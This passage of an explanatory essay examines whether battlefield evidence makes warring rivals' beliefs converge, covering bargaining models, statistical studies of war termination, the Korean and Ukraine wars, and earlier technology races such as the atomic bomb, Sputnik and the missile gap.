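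These figures assume that A keeps its word once B accepts, but nobody enforces contracts between enemies. If a weak B accepts 55, A learns that B is weak, and can go back to war or threaten to do so until B settles for less. In the worst case, B ends up with 30, its value for fighting. A weak B expects this, so it refuses every offer that a strong B would refuse. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because each concession becomes the starting point for the next demand.

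Fearon explained in his 2007 draft why A can't overcome the ratchet effect with one generous payment. The payment would have to compensate a weak B for poor terms from then on. If B cares enough about the future, a payment that large would also tempt a strong B to take the money and go back to fighting, so A would learn nothing from B's acceptance.

A can only fight and see whether B survives. Suppose A is a government that thinks the odds are nine to one that the rebels, B, are weak, that weak rebels would last three years on average, and that strong ones would never collapse. Suppose it would offer the strong rebels' terms once it thought the two types equally likely. Each year the rebels survive cuts the odds that they are weak by a factor of about 1.4, so the odds take more than six and a half years to become even. During this time both sides may make offers that neither expects the other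 to accept, which Fearon and Jin call fighting rather than bargaining. The war then ends suddenly, when the government makes an offer that either type of rebels would accept.

Holding out like this is worthwhile for weak rebels only because they have some chance of surviving until the better offer arrives. The length of the war also depends on what they would get if the government discovered that they were weak. If they could still expect to keep as much as 50 in the example, some of them may accept an early offer, although a long stretch of fighting can still follow.

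In *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, Langlois and Langlois (2011) challenge Slantchev's principle more directly. In the models that support the principle, the sides take turns, so a refusal always brings a fixed delay before the next offer. Langlois and Langlois let both sides make or accept offers at any moment. The rivals then hold to extreme positions until much of the war is over instead of conceding gradually. Each hopes that the other will give in, even though they learn about each other as time passes.

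This model produces long wars without uncertainty about military capabilities, which conflicts with Fearon and Jin's finding that private costs hardly delay a settlement. But Fearon and Jin let only the uninformed side make offers, while in this model both sides have private information and choose when to speak. Real enemies also have that choice, which suggests that the quick settlements in the private-costs case depend a good deal on the rule about who makes the offers.

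### What fighting doesn't reveal

Battles are better evidence of an enemy's strength than of its aims. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, was willing to believe this might be only the first step in an eastward expansion, but warned against rushing to conclusions. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses his remark to show how uncertain Britain was about Hitler's ambitions. A side that wants one province and a side that wants the whole country may fight the first battles in the same way, so their opponent could not tell from a war over the province which of the two it faced.

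Even evidence of an opponent's strength can mislead if that strength wears out. In *Rational Quagmires* (Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman, 2020), a government fights rebels whose strength declines during the war, and it does not know how much strength they have left. The longer the rebels hold out, the more confident the government may become that they are about to collapse. Suppose it thinks they are equally likely to collapse in each of the next ten years. At the start, the chance of a collapse within a year is 10%. If the rebels are still fighting after five years, it is 20%, and after eight years it is 50%. The government has learned that the rebels were stronger than it expected, but also that they must be closer to collapse.

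In Fearon and Jin's model, the government draws the opposite conclusion from the rebels' survival, because strong rebels never weaken. Whether a long war makes the stronger side more or less willing to compromise therefore depends on whether it thinks its opponent's capacity to resist is permanent or running down. Krainin and colleagues apply their argument to the United States in Vietnam. They also find that reducing the government's uncertainty, or making it better able to commit to a course of action, can make war more likely.

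States can also create new private information while the old is disappearing. They run secret exercises and test weapons to find out how strong they are, and their rivals may not know about these tests. According to *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026), Russia held its 1999 Zapad exercises partly to judge how assertive its foreign policy should be. In the paper's model of two states, A and B, neither knows B's strength at first. B can spend resources to find out before A makes a single offer, and A cannot see whether B has done so.

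Suppose that the prize is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and B's chance of winning lies somewhere between 35% and 65%, with every value equally likely. Fighting is then worth between 25 and 55 to B, and 40 on average. If A thinks that B hasn't tested its strength, it offers 40, the least that B will accept. But this offer also makes a test most useful to B, because B is only just willing to accept, and any sign that it is stronger than average would lead it to refuse. A test is worth 3.75 to B, because half the time it would show that fighting is worth more than 40, by 7.5 on average.

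If a test costs more than 3.75, B doesn't run it, and the two sides settle. If it costs less than about 1.7, B always tests. A expects this and offers 45, and war breaks out in the third of cases where fighting is worth more than 45 to B. Between these costs, B tests some of the time, and A doesn't know whether it has. A's offer must stay low enough to make the test worthwhile for B, so it falls as the cost rises. The risk of war therefore climbs to about 43% as the cost approaches 3.75, then drops to zero above it.

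So war is most likely when testing is moderately expensive, even though B tests less often than it would if testing were cheap. But secret tests do not always make war more likely. If B's strength varies much more widely, A prefers to make a lower offer to a B that it thinks has tested. A B that has not tested rejects that offer, while one that has tested and found itself weak accepts it, so learning prevents some wars that A would otherwise have started by mistake.

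### Deals that one side would later break

Rivals who agree completely about the odds may still fight because of a commitment problem. This happens when a deal that both would accept today fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, and both sides know its chance will fall to 30% next year. Holding the prize is worth 10 this year and 90 over all later years. Each side loses 10 by fighting, and a war permanently decides who holds the prize. If A fights now, it can expect 70 − 10 = 60, and B can expect 30 − 10 = 20. Both sides would therefore prefer any permanent division that gives A between 60 and 80 to war. Suppose they agree on 65 for A.

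Next year the prize will be worth 90, and B will have a 70% chance of winning it. Fighting will be worth 63 − 10 = 53 to B, while its 35% share under the agreement will be worth only 31.5, so B will demand new terms. A can then keep at most 90 − 53 = 37. Even if B also gives A all of this year's benefit, A gets at most 47, compared with 60 from attacking now. The two sides therefore fight even though both know the exact odds for this year and next.

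The size and speed of the shift matter. If A's chance fell only to 60%, fighting next year would be worth 26 to B, and A could keep up to 64. Adding this year's 10 would give A up to 74, so some terms would be better for A than war, and B would not want to break them. A large shift spread over many years could also be harmless, since each year's concession would have to make up for only a small part of it.

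Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several explanations of war that had seemed separate. The example above is a preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival overtakes it. In a pre-emptive war, whoever strikes first gains an advantage, so power shifts sharply towards the attacker. States may also bargain over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up high ground will be weaker in later talks, and its rival cannot credibly promise not to use the advantage.

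Powell applies similar reasoning to prizes that nobody can divide. Two claimants to a throne could draw lots instead of fighting, but the loser would have no reason to respect the result if he could still raise an army.

He also describes a commitment problem that can arise without a large shift in power. Two states may be able to keep the peace only by maintaining expensive armies forever. If deterring an attack would cost more in the long run than trying to remove the threat, a state may choose war even though it knows how strong its rival is and expects no shift in power.

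When there is a commitment problem, new information may bring war closer. In the standard models of private information, a state that knew exactly what its rival required would always rather concede it than fight. Powell thinks this gives an odd account of the 1930s. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying Hitler. After he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain grew more confident that satisfying him would take more than it was willing to concede, and it became more willing to fight. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, he could not "see any way of accommodating him."

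Powell accepts that information may still have mattered on the German side. Hitler had reason to doubt that Britain would stand firm over Poland because it had backed down over Czechoslovakia. Powell finds it harder to use this doubt to explain Germany's plans for an all-out air offensive and invasion in the summer of 1940, since by then Britain had shown that it would fight.

As Fearon points out, a commitment problem alone cannot easily explain a war that ends in a negotiated settlement. If A attacks because B will be stronger next year, winning one battle does not make B's promises more reliable. The war should continue until one side defeats the other, or until something from outside, such as a foreign guarantor, makes an agreement enforceable. Many wars end in talks, which suggests that learning helps to end them. The ratchet effect combines the commitment and information problems, since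 the weak side cannot trust the strong side's promises, but battlefield evidence can still end the war.

Waiting for the evidence to bring a settlement therefore makes sense in some of these conflicts but not in others. Repeated signals eventually remove the risk of war in Fey's model, and Yildiz's optimists settle once there is little left to learn. Evidence also works under the ratchet effect, though it may take years. Secret testing can bring back some of the uncertainty that public fighting removes. Evidence does not help when the problem is a shift in power, because the two sides have no disagreement for it to correct. An outside analyst who convinced A in the example that its chance would fall to 30% next year would only give A a reason to attack now. Fearon and Jin suggest that outsiders should offer better military analysis when the problem is mutual optimism, and guarantees when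 one side fears what the other will do after a deal.

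## Do real wars end when beliefs converge?

If rivals learn from battles how strong they are, a war should become more likely to end as the fighting goes on. Nobody can track a government's beliefs during a war, so political scientists have tested this idea with things they can count, such as days of battle, victories and deaths, and their results depend a good deal on which measure they use.

### Days of battle

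Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, uses a US Army data set on 379 battles in fifteen twentieth-century wars, from the Russo-Japanese War to Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon. He divides the larger wars into pairs of opponents, 35 in all, because some pairs stopped fighting earlier than others. For each pair, he asks why the war ended after one battle rather than another. He measures information by the number of days the two armies have spent in battle so far, which averages about 64.

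Ramsay compares two accounts of how states learn during war. If both sides start out too optimistic and battles correct them, as in Smith and Stam's model, the chance that a war ends should rise as battle days accumulate. But if some states are bluffing about their willingness to fight, they soon drop out and leave the determined opponents fighting each other, so the chance that the war ends should rise at first and then fall. To avoid assuming either pattern, Ramsay uses a spline regression, which fits a smooth curve to the data and penalises unnecessary bends.

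The curve shows the chance of a war ending, which rises over the first thirty or forty battle days and then falls for most of the curve's length. After 250 to 300 battle days, a war is less likely to end than it was after the first battle. The chance climbs steeply again only in the very longest wars, probably because one side is exhausted. Ramsay concludes that the data offer little support for the idea that battles steadily correct over-optimistic beliefs, and more support for the idea that they weed out bluffers. The curve keeps its shape when he leaves out the Second World War or the Arab-Israeli wars. When he allows for differences between individual wars and decades, the result is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.114).

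He also measures how surprising each battle was by comparing each side's losses with the earlier trend. The most surprising results raise the chance that the war ends after that battle from about 8% to about 25%, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The direction of the results has a clearer effect. Each additional net victory for the state that started the war lowers the chance of peace by about one percentage point.

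Ramsay's curve may count less against learning than he suggests, because rivals can learn steadily in every war and still produce a curve like his when a researcher pools the wars. Suppose that in a hundred wars like the earlier Beta example, half the pairs of rivals hold their beliefs loosely and need five battles to reach a deal, while the other half hold them firmly and need fifty. The disagreement shrinks after every battle in every war, yet fifty wars end after the fifth battle, none ends in the next forty-four, and the rest end after the fiftieth. The chance of peace therefore rises, collapses, and rises again. Ramsay's test does count against the view that most rivals learn at a similar pace.

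His data also leave out naval battles, including Japan's victory over the Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905, and mostly cover wars that involved Western powers or Israel.

### Victories and deaths

Min (2025), in *Words of War*, uses a larger sample of 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For each of the wars' 36,834 days, he records whether the two sides were negotiating. He also records the dates and winners of 1,708 battles. He measures information by how one-sided the recent fighting has been. He counts a victory for the state that started the war as +1 and a victory for its target as −1, adds up the battles that ended in the previous sixty days, and ignores the sign of the total. Three victories for one side and none for the other score 3, while two victories for each side score 0.

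Min then uses a multistate model, which medical researchers use to follow patients from one stage of a disease to the next. He uses it to estimate separately what moves a war from fighting into talks, from talks back to fighting, and from talks to a settlement. He analyses wars before and after 1945 separately because governments and international organisations put much more pressure on warring states to negotiate in the later period.

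| | Wars before 1945 | Wars after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of war-days with talks | 11% | 28% |
| Share of negotiation periods that outsiders brought about | 23% | 67% |
| Effect of one more net victory on the chance that talks start | +15% | +9%, but possibly zero |
| Effect of one more net victory on the chance that talks produce a settlement | +27% | +122% (plausible range 18% to 316%) |

Before 1945, governments mostly talked when one side was clearly winning, and those talks often ended the war. In later wars they often talked because outsiders pushed them to, however the fighting was going. An average over both centuries would hide this change. Talks that the warring states sought themselves make a war about twelve times as likely to end on the following day, while talks that outsiders brought about make it about three times as likely.

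Ignoring the sign of the total may hide opposite effects in another way. In Fey's model, a defeat for the side making the offers can raise the risk of war, while a victory lowers it. Min would score both results the same, so their effects could partly cancel out in his estimates.

It is also hard to tell whether one-sided fighting ends wars because the loser learns something or just because it is weakened. A state that has lost ten forts has less to fight with, and might concede even if it had known the odds all along. Min finds that recent battles affect the chance of a settlement, but that the balance of victories over the whole war has little effect on negotiations. This is some evidence for learning, since older losses should matter too if lost forts were the main reason for conceding. But a recent run of defeats might also mean that an army has just begun to collapse.

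In *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016), the political scientist Alex Weisiger tracks deaths instead of victories, using data on when each country suffered its battle deaths in every war on a standard list of wars between states. He finds that wars are more likely to end in a settlement after more extensive fighting, and that countries are more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results have got worse. Short bursts of intense fighting do not bring a settlement closer. If suffering alone ended wars, a sudden rise in deaths should bring a settlement closer, so this last result makes that explanation less likely.

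More fighting therefore goes with a higher chance of peace in Weisiger's data, but not over most of the range in Ramsay's. The results may differ partly because Weisiger covers many wars that Ramsay leaves out, and partly because they count different things. Min argues that battles are a better measure of information than deaths, because a government may have expected heavy losses and decided that the objective was worth them. Estimates of deaths also vary widely, from 7,000 to 16,000 for the battle of Tuyutí in Paraguay's war against its neighbours in the 1860s. But lists of battles are incomplete too. Min's contains only fifty battles for the whole Vietnam War, while the two world wars account for nearly half of his data.

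### Wars of optimism and wars of mistrust

If wars have different causes, a study that pools them will include some that learning can end and some that it can't. Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) starts from how much wars differ, calling a war long if it lasts more than a year and intense if deaths accumulate quickly.

| Type of war | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
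| Short, low intensity | 43% | 2% | Falklands, Kosovo |
| Short, high intensity | 29% | 3% | Persian Gulf, Russo-Finnish War |
| Long, low intensity | 18% | 9% | Vietnam, Franco-Turkish War |
| Long, high intensity | 10% | 86% | World wars, Iran–Iraq |

Weisiger argues that a war caused by mutual optimism can be long or intense but not both, because at least one side quickly learns from fierce fighting that it was too optimistic. In 1866 Prussia and Austria went to war over which of them would dominate Germany. Prussia won the battle of Königgrätz, and the war was over less than two months after it began. Leaders who start wars for their own political benefit face a similar limit, since they can't hide the losses from their people for long if the fighting is intense.

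Weisiger argues that the most destructive wars come from commitment problems, which the results of battles seldom remove. When a declining state attacks to stop a rival's rise, the attack can create a second commitment problem by convincing the target that the attacker is aggressive by nature. He argues that this often happens because the attacker justifies itself by accusing the target of hostile plans it never had. The target sees these accusations as a pretext, concludes that the attacker would break any agreement, and may refuse to settle until it has removed the attacker's government.

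The political scientist Dan Reiter reaches a related conclusion from case studies in *How Wars End* (2009). Britain did not seek terms after France fell in 1940, despite severe defeats on the battlefield. Reiter argues that British leaders did not trust Hitler to respect a settlement, so the defeats made them no keener to negotiate one.

Weisiger supports his argument with statistical tests and with cases from Paraguay to the Persian Gulf. But years of killing can also create mistrust. A long and bloody war may have begun because both sides were too optimistic and continued because neither believed the other's promises anymore. So we cannot tell what started a war from its length alone.

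### Korea: agreement about the odds, and two more years of war

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, its leader, Kim Il-sung, expected to win within a month. He nearly did, but in September troops under the United Nations Command, a coalition led by the United States, landed at Incheon behind the North Korean army, which fled north within two weeks. The Command had set out only to restore the old border, but it now decided to eliminate the North Korean state, believing that Kim's government would surrender and China would stay out of the war. On 24 November it began an offensive meant to bring the troops home by Christmas. The Chinese army attacked the next day with more than 300,000 men and drove the Command's troops back down the peninsula.

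Each side had become too optimistic after a success, and a large defeat had then corrected its view. The Command had mistakenly treated its victory over North Korea at Incheon as a good sign for the whole war, though it was very weak evidence of what China would do. In the spring of 1951 a Chinese offensive also failed, and by mid-June the front had settled near the 38th parallel, where the war had started. According to Min, leaders on both sides had by then privately concluded that neither could win outright.

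Talks to end the Korean War began in July 1951, and in November the two sides agreed to draw the armistice line along the existing front. Yet they kept fighting until July 1953. According to *Truce Tent and Fighting Front*, a US Army history by Hermes, neither side sought a decisive battlefield victory during these two years. Even so, China suffered half of its casualties after the talks began.

The main obstacle was what to do with prisoners of war. Many of the Command's prisoners did not want to return to China or North Korea, and President Truman refused to force them, partly on moral grounds. China and North Korea insisted on getting everyone back. The historian David Cheng Chang argues that this dispute, which concerned about 21,000 Chinese prisoners, prolonged the war by more than a year.

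By this stage the two sides largely agreed on the military odds. They did not know who would give way first, and fighting over a hill could reveal little about that. Fearon and Jin find that uncertainty about the other side's costs should lead to a quick settlement, but Korea looks more like the model of Langlois and Langlois, in which each side holds to an extreme position and hopes its rival will tire. It also mattered who bore the losses. Stalin encouraged the Chinese and North Koreans, whose armies bore most of them, to bargain hard because a longer war would drain the United States.

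Min uses the transcripts of the talks to test how closely the negotiators' statements followed the fighting. He classified 800 passages by hand as sincere if they dealt only with the substance of an armistice, and insincere if they contained hostility, accusations or stonewalling. He then trained a statistical model to classify the rest, 13,526 statements in all, and found that 61% were sincere. At the main negotiating table, a statement by the United Nations Command had about a 38% chance of being sincere when the front had recently been quiet and casualties low. When both movement and casualties were at their highest, the chance was about 70%. The Command was more sincere after losing ground, and the communist side was more sincere after more of its soldiers were captured.

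The negotiators' progress towards an agreement was uneven, however. They alternated between practical discussion and abuse, and in February 1952 China and North Korea reopened a nearly settled question by proposing the Soviet Union, whose pilots were secretly fighting for them, as a neutral supervisor of the armistice. Min's measure tracks the tone of the talks more than the distance between the two sides' demands, so it can't show how far their beliefs had converged. But it suggests that negotiators took the talks more seriously when the fighting gave them new information. Once a stable front had convinced both sides that they could not win, they learned little more from it.

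The deadlock seems to have ended mostly because of events outside the battlefield. Stalin died in March 1953, and the new Soviet leaders, who were more concerned with their own hold on power, urged China and North Korea to resolve the prisoner dispute. According to PBS (2004), his death also made the supply of Soviet weapons less certain, and two last attempts to gain territory failed. The United States also had a new president, Eisenhower, who during his campaign had mentioned using atomic weapons. In June the communist side accepted an offer that did not return all the prisoners, and both sides signed the armistice on 27 July.

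### Ukraine: one belief corrected, others left standing

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it sent columns towards Kyiv, apparently expecting the government to fall within days. Many Western officials also expected the city to fall quickly. Ukrainian forces stopped the advance, and by early April Russia had withdrawn from the north of the country. The failed advance was an unusually clear signal that Ukraine was stronger than Russia had thought.

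Russia seems to have learned from its failure at Kyiv, since it stopped trying to take the capital and concentrated on the east and south. But the failure did not show that Russia would lose a longer war, because Russia had more people and weapons than Ukraine and could still hope to outlast it and the countries arming it. In late March, negotiators in Istanbul drafted an outline under which Ukraine would be neutral in return for security guarantees. The talks broke down that spring, partly over who would have to defend Ukraine if Russia attacked again and how large an army Ukraine could keep.

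The same results made Ukraine more confident, and it demanded that Russia leave all Ukrainian territory, including Crimea. In September 2022 it recaptured most of what it had lost in the Kharkiv region. Russia responded by calling up 300,000 reservists and declaring four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, but in November Ukraine also recaptured the city of Kherson. A large counteroffensive in the summer of 2023 tested Ukraine's optimism and failed to break through the Russian lines. By 2025 Ukraine was willing to stop fighting along the existing front, which was much less than it had demanded in 2022.

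In the talks that the United States arranged in 2025 and early 2026, Russia demanded the part of the Donetsk region that Ukraine still controlled. Ukraine refused to give it up and wanted guarantees that other countries would help if Russia attacked again. At the start of 2026, nearly four years after Russia's retreat from Kyiv, the two armies were still fighting.

The Beta example leaves out two features of this war that help explain why the evidence did not end it sooner. In the example, A's chance of winning a battle never changes, so old results are as useful as new ones. In Ukraine, the military balance kept shifting with new weapons, above all drones, and with changes in foreign aid and the number of available soldiers, so a battle in 2022 was a poor guide to one in 2025. The outcome also depended on how long the United States and Europe would keep supporting Ukraine. Their governments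 and voters would decide that, so the two armies could not learn it by fighting.

The other obstacle is mistrust. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons left on its territory. Russia broke that promise, so Ukraine has reason to fear that it would use a ceasefire to rearm, even if the two sides agree about the present odds. The war is also long and intense, and Weisiger traces such wars to commitment problems. But it seems to have begun with a serious error about Ukraine's strength, so it may be one of the wars that began with optimism and continued because of mistrust.

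### Do leaders explain defeats away?

All these tests assume that leaders learn from what happens on the battlefield. Many psychologists would doubt that. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it did not. Each group found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and reported holding its original view more strongly afterwards. If generals read battle reports in the same way, more fighting could leave both sides more confident of winning.

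The reports may be slanted before any leader sees them. Min notes that the United Nations Command's daily reports from Korea mention gains far more often than losses, although the war began and ended near the same line. Mentions of gains don't show how much ground was involved, but he acknowledges that the Command may have understated its losses.

*Learning from the Battlefield* finds that new leaders with no political ties to whoever was in power when the war began are more likely to take over when the war is going badly, and more likely to end it. This is especially true in autocracies. It might mean that the people who chose a war find it hard to accept that they were wrong. But a leader who knows the war is lost may also keep fighting because he expects to lose power, or worse, if he admits it. The two explanations predict much the same behaviour, so we can't tell from this result alone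 whether the old leaders failed to learn.

A defeat is nevertheless harder to explain away than a forecast. A leader can dismiss an analyst's prediction by questioning its assumptions, and nothing forces him to find out who was right. After losing a city, he can blame bad weather or an incompetent general, but he no longer holds the city. Russian officials described the withdrawal from around Kyiv as a gesture of goodwill to help the talks, but the army still changed its plans.

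Leaders who discount bad news can therefore still learn, but more slowly. Suppose A in the Beta example counts each defeat as only half a defeat, perhaps because it blames bad luck. B counts every battle fully and was right from the start that A wins only 40% of them. After fifty battles, of which A has won twenty, A puts its chance at 27/45, or 60%, while B still puts it at 40%. The gap is now 20 points, small enough for them to settle. Without the bias, they would have reached that point after five battles.

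However many battles A loses, its estimate only falls towards 4/7, or about 57%, and never reaches 40%, so the rivals always remain at least 17 points apart. They eventually reach a deal if the total cost of fighting is 20% of the prize, but never do if it is 10%.

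## Did earlier arms and technology races correct the racers' beliefs?

A battle shows both armies the same result at the same moment, but rivals in a race rarely get shared evidence like this. Each works separately, often in secret, and learns about the other from whatever the other launches, tests, publishes or fails to hide. If one rival hears nothing from the other for a year, it can't tell whether the other is stuck or hiding a success.

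Racers may also doubt whether anyone can win the prize, which armies seldom doubt. Two states fighting over a province know that it exists, while two laboratories may be spending money on something impossible. News of a rival's progress is therefore evidence about both the rival's strength and whether the goal is achievable, so a laggard may be discouraged by the rival's strength but encouraged that the goal seems within reach.

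### Bad news about the rival, good news about the goal

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, considers a firm whose rival has just passed an intermediate stage of a research project. The firm is now less likely to win, but it also has reason to think the project is easier than it had feared. Choi sums up the second reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?"

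Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, build a model in which both reactions matter. Two competing laboratories must complete two steps, and the first may be impossible. Suppose the prize is worth 100, work costs each laboratory 10 a year, and each can see the other's progress. Breakthroughs come at random, but on average the first step, if possible, takes a laboratory one year and the second takes four.

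If both laboratories know that the first step is possible, each can expect to gain about 21 from the race. When one completes that step, the laggard still has a 40% chance of winning, because it will probably catch up during the leader's long second step. After costs, that chance is worth about 16, so the laggard's expected gain has fallen by 5.

Now suppose each laboratory thinks there is only an even chance that the first step is possible. It can then expect to gain about 4. If a rival succeeds, the laggard learns that the step is possible, and its expected gain rises to the same 16. With these numbers, a rival's success raises the expected gain of any laboratory that had put the chance below about 89%.

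A laggard may drop out of the race even after good news about the goal. If work cost 18 a year instead of 10, the laggard would expect to spend about 43 for a 40% chance of winning 100. That chance is worth only 40 on average, so the laggard would drop out and leave the leader to finish alone.

Firms can also learn from a rival's failures. In Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (1997), firms that go on without success become more pessimistic, spend less and may leave the race. In the example, two laboratories that can see each other fail both start by putting the chance that the project can work at 50%. After six months without success, they have lowered it to about 27%, and both give up. A laboratory that sees only its own failures still puts the chance at about 37% and carries on. Malueg and Tsutsui find that, for given beliefs, each firm tends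 to spend more when it has more competitors, but the number of competitors also affects how quickly beliefs change.

Bimpikis and colleagues study whether and when a contest organiser should publish competitors' partial progress. Hiding it makes it more likely that someone eventually finishes, because competitors are slower to lose hope. Publishing it tends to make successful contests finish sooner. Staying silent for a period and then announcing progress can work better than either, at least when the first step looks unlikely to succeed and the second would take much longer.

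Firms and governments in a race have no organiser, and each decides for itself what to reveal. A firm that publishes a breakthrough may discourage its rivals or show them that the project is worth pursuing. Choi suggests this may help explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations.

Even a rival's decision to stay in the race is informative. In the dice game, Alice had to treat Bob's willingness to play as a warning. In a race towards an uncertain goal, a rival that keeps spending may know something encouraging about the project, and one that quits may know something discouraging. Moscarini and Squintani (2007), in *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information*, find that firms with private information about how hard the invention is tend to follow each other, and that pessimistic ones leave too early. Similarly, *Fighting for Lemons* shows that in contests for a prize of unknown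 value, losing a round is also a sign that the rival values the prize highly.

Rivals at war usually learn how to divide something they both already wanted, but in a race they may learn that the prize is worth more effort than they had thought.

### The atomic bomb

After German scientists split uranium in 1938, several European physicists, among them Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a weapon. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people believed Germany might have a lead of up to two years. One worrying hint that reached the Allies was that Germany was accumulating heavy water. The New York Review of Books notes that the only use anyone could think of for it was to cause a chain reaction in uranium.

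Germany had almost stopped racing. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never built up a large industrial programme. The Allies did not know this. General Leslie Groves, head of the American-led Manhattan Project to build the bomb, sent a team called the Alsos Mission to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out how far Germany had got. In November 1944 the team reached the university at Strasbourg. HistoryNet recounts that the team's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found a trove of papers there, including letters with Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one soon.

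The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany was no longer a threat, but almost all his colleagues stayed, and the work went on at full speed. By then the project had built its main factories, so finishing the bomb would cost little compared with what the government had already spent. The bomb also had uses besides countering Germany. Germany surrendered two months before the first test, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which it had never regarded as a serious rival in the race to build one.

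Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, argue that uncertainty about German progress helps explain why the Manhattan Project put development ahead of safety. They cite Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to support the research but said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. Evidence of German weakness might have mattered more in 1942, when most of the money had not yet been spent.

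German physicists were mistaken in the opposite direction. According to Time, Goudsmit told the US Senate that they had thought the Allies were even further from a bomb than Germany was. Nobody corrected them during the war, because the Allies kept their project secret. The British were holding ten of these scientists in a country house when news of Hiroshima came. When the British told them, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it.

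Hiroshima gave the Soviet Union evidence that the bomb could work. Soviet spies had already reported on the American project, and the country had a small programme of its own. Within two weeks of the bombing, Stalin had set up a committee with sweeping powers to run a much larger one. The United States also published an official account of its project, which described several ways to produce the material for a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, although American intelligence agencies had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. Five months after the test, President Truman ordered work to continue on a hydrogen bomb. So success by either the leader or the laggard made the other speed up.

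### Sputnik

Most Americans took their country's technical lead for granted until 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. A month later it launched a second, which weighed about 500 kilograms. The rocket for America's first attempt exploded on the launch pad in December, and the first American satellite to reach orbit, in January 1958, weighed 14 kilograms.

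The Sputnik launches were strong evidence that Soviet rockets could lift heavy loads, and so could probably carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. They were much weaker evidence about Soviet science in general. The Soviet Union needed a larger rocket partly because its warheads were heavier. The launches also did not show how many missiles Soviet factories could build. President Eisenhower's government was less surprised than the public. Its advisers had warned in 1955 that the first country to launch a satellite would gain prestige, and in September 1956 the US Army had fired a rocket that could probably have launched one if its last stage had carried fuel.

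The United States responded as a laggard that thought it could still win. In 1958 it created NASA and passed a law to pay for more teaching of science and languages. After the Soviet Union sent the first man into space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his advisers to name a space project the United States could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recommended a landing on the Moon. He reasoned that it would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviet Union's existing ones, so the Soviet lead would give it little advantage.

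His advice agrees with the economic analysis in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, which concludes that a follower should drop out if the leader can be sure of staying ahead, but should compete hard if it has a chance of jumping ahead. The United States gave itself that chance by choosing a more distant finishing line.

### The missile gap

Sputnik also led Americans to expect a large Soviet force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Declassified National Intelligence Estimates, in which the American agencies set out their joint view, show how far the expected number fell:

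| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 missiles in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time |

Later accounts usually put the true number in 1961 at four launchers, or a few more if they include the test site. Published figures differ partly because some are for missiles and others for launchers, and partly because politicians and journalists often used higher numbers than the agencies had agreed on.

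The evidence came mostly from photographs. American U-2 spy planes had found no missile bases apart from the test site, but they had flown over only part of the country, so there could have been bases elsewhere. In August 1960 a satellite from the Corona programme sent back its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. As later satellites photographed more of the likely sites and found few missiles, the estimates fell sharply. Air Force intelligence saw the same evidence and still believed in September 1961 that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers. Like a rival with a firm prior in the Beta example, it needed more evidence than the others to change its mind.

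Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and in March 1961 he raised the planned number of missile submarines from 19 to 29 and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman, the new American ICBM. He did not reverse these decisions after the September estimate. The photographs showed what the Soviet Union had in 1961, but Minuteman was meant to match what it might have five years later. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 41 missile submarines. In a speech that year, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara said the country would not have built such a large force if it had known more about Soviet plans.

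By 1961 the United States had learned that it was ahead. That October McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described American superiority in enough detail to show Khrushchev that his bluff had failed. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year, which many historians see partly as a cheap way of narrowing the real gap. The Soviet Union then built ICBMs faster than American analysts expected and had more of them than the United States by about 1970. Although both countries had known since 1961 who was ahead, they did not agree to limit their missile forces until 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

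### The naval race before 1914

Warships are much harder to hide than missiles or laboratories, since building one takes two or three years in a shipyard that foreign visitors can often see. The race between Britain and Germany to build battleships therefore looks like one where the rivals should have learned quickly.

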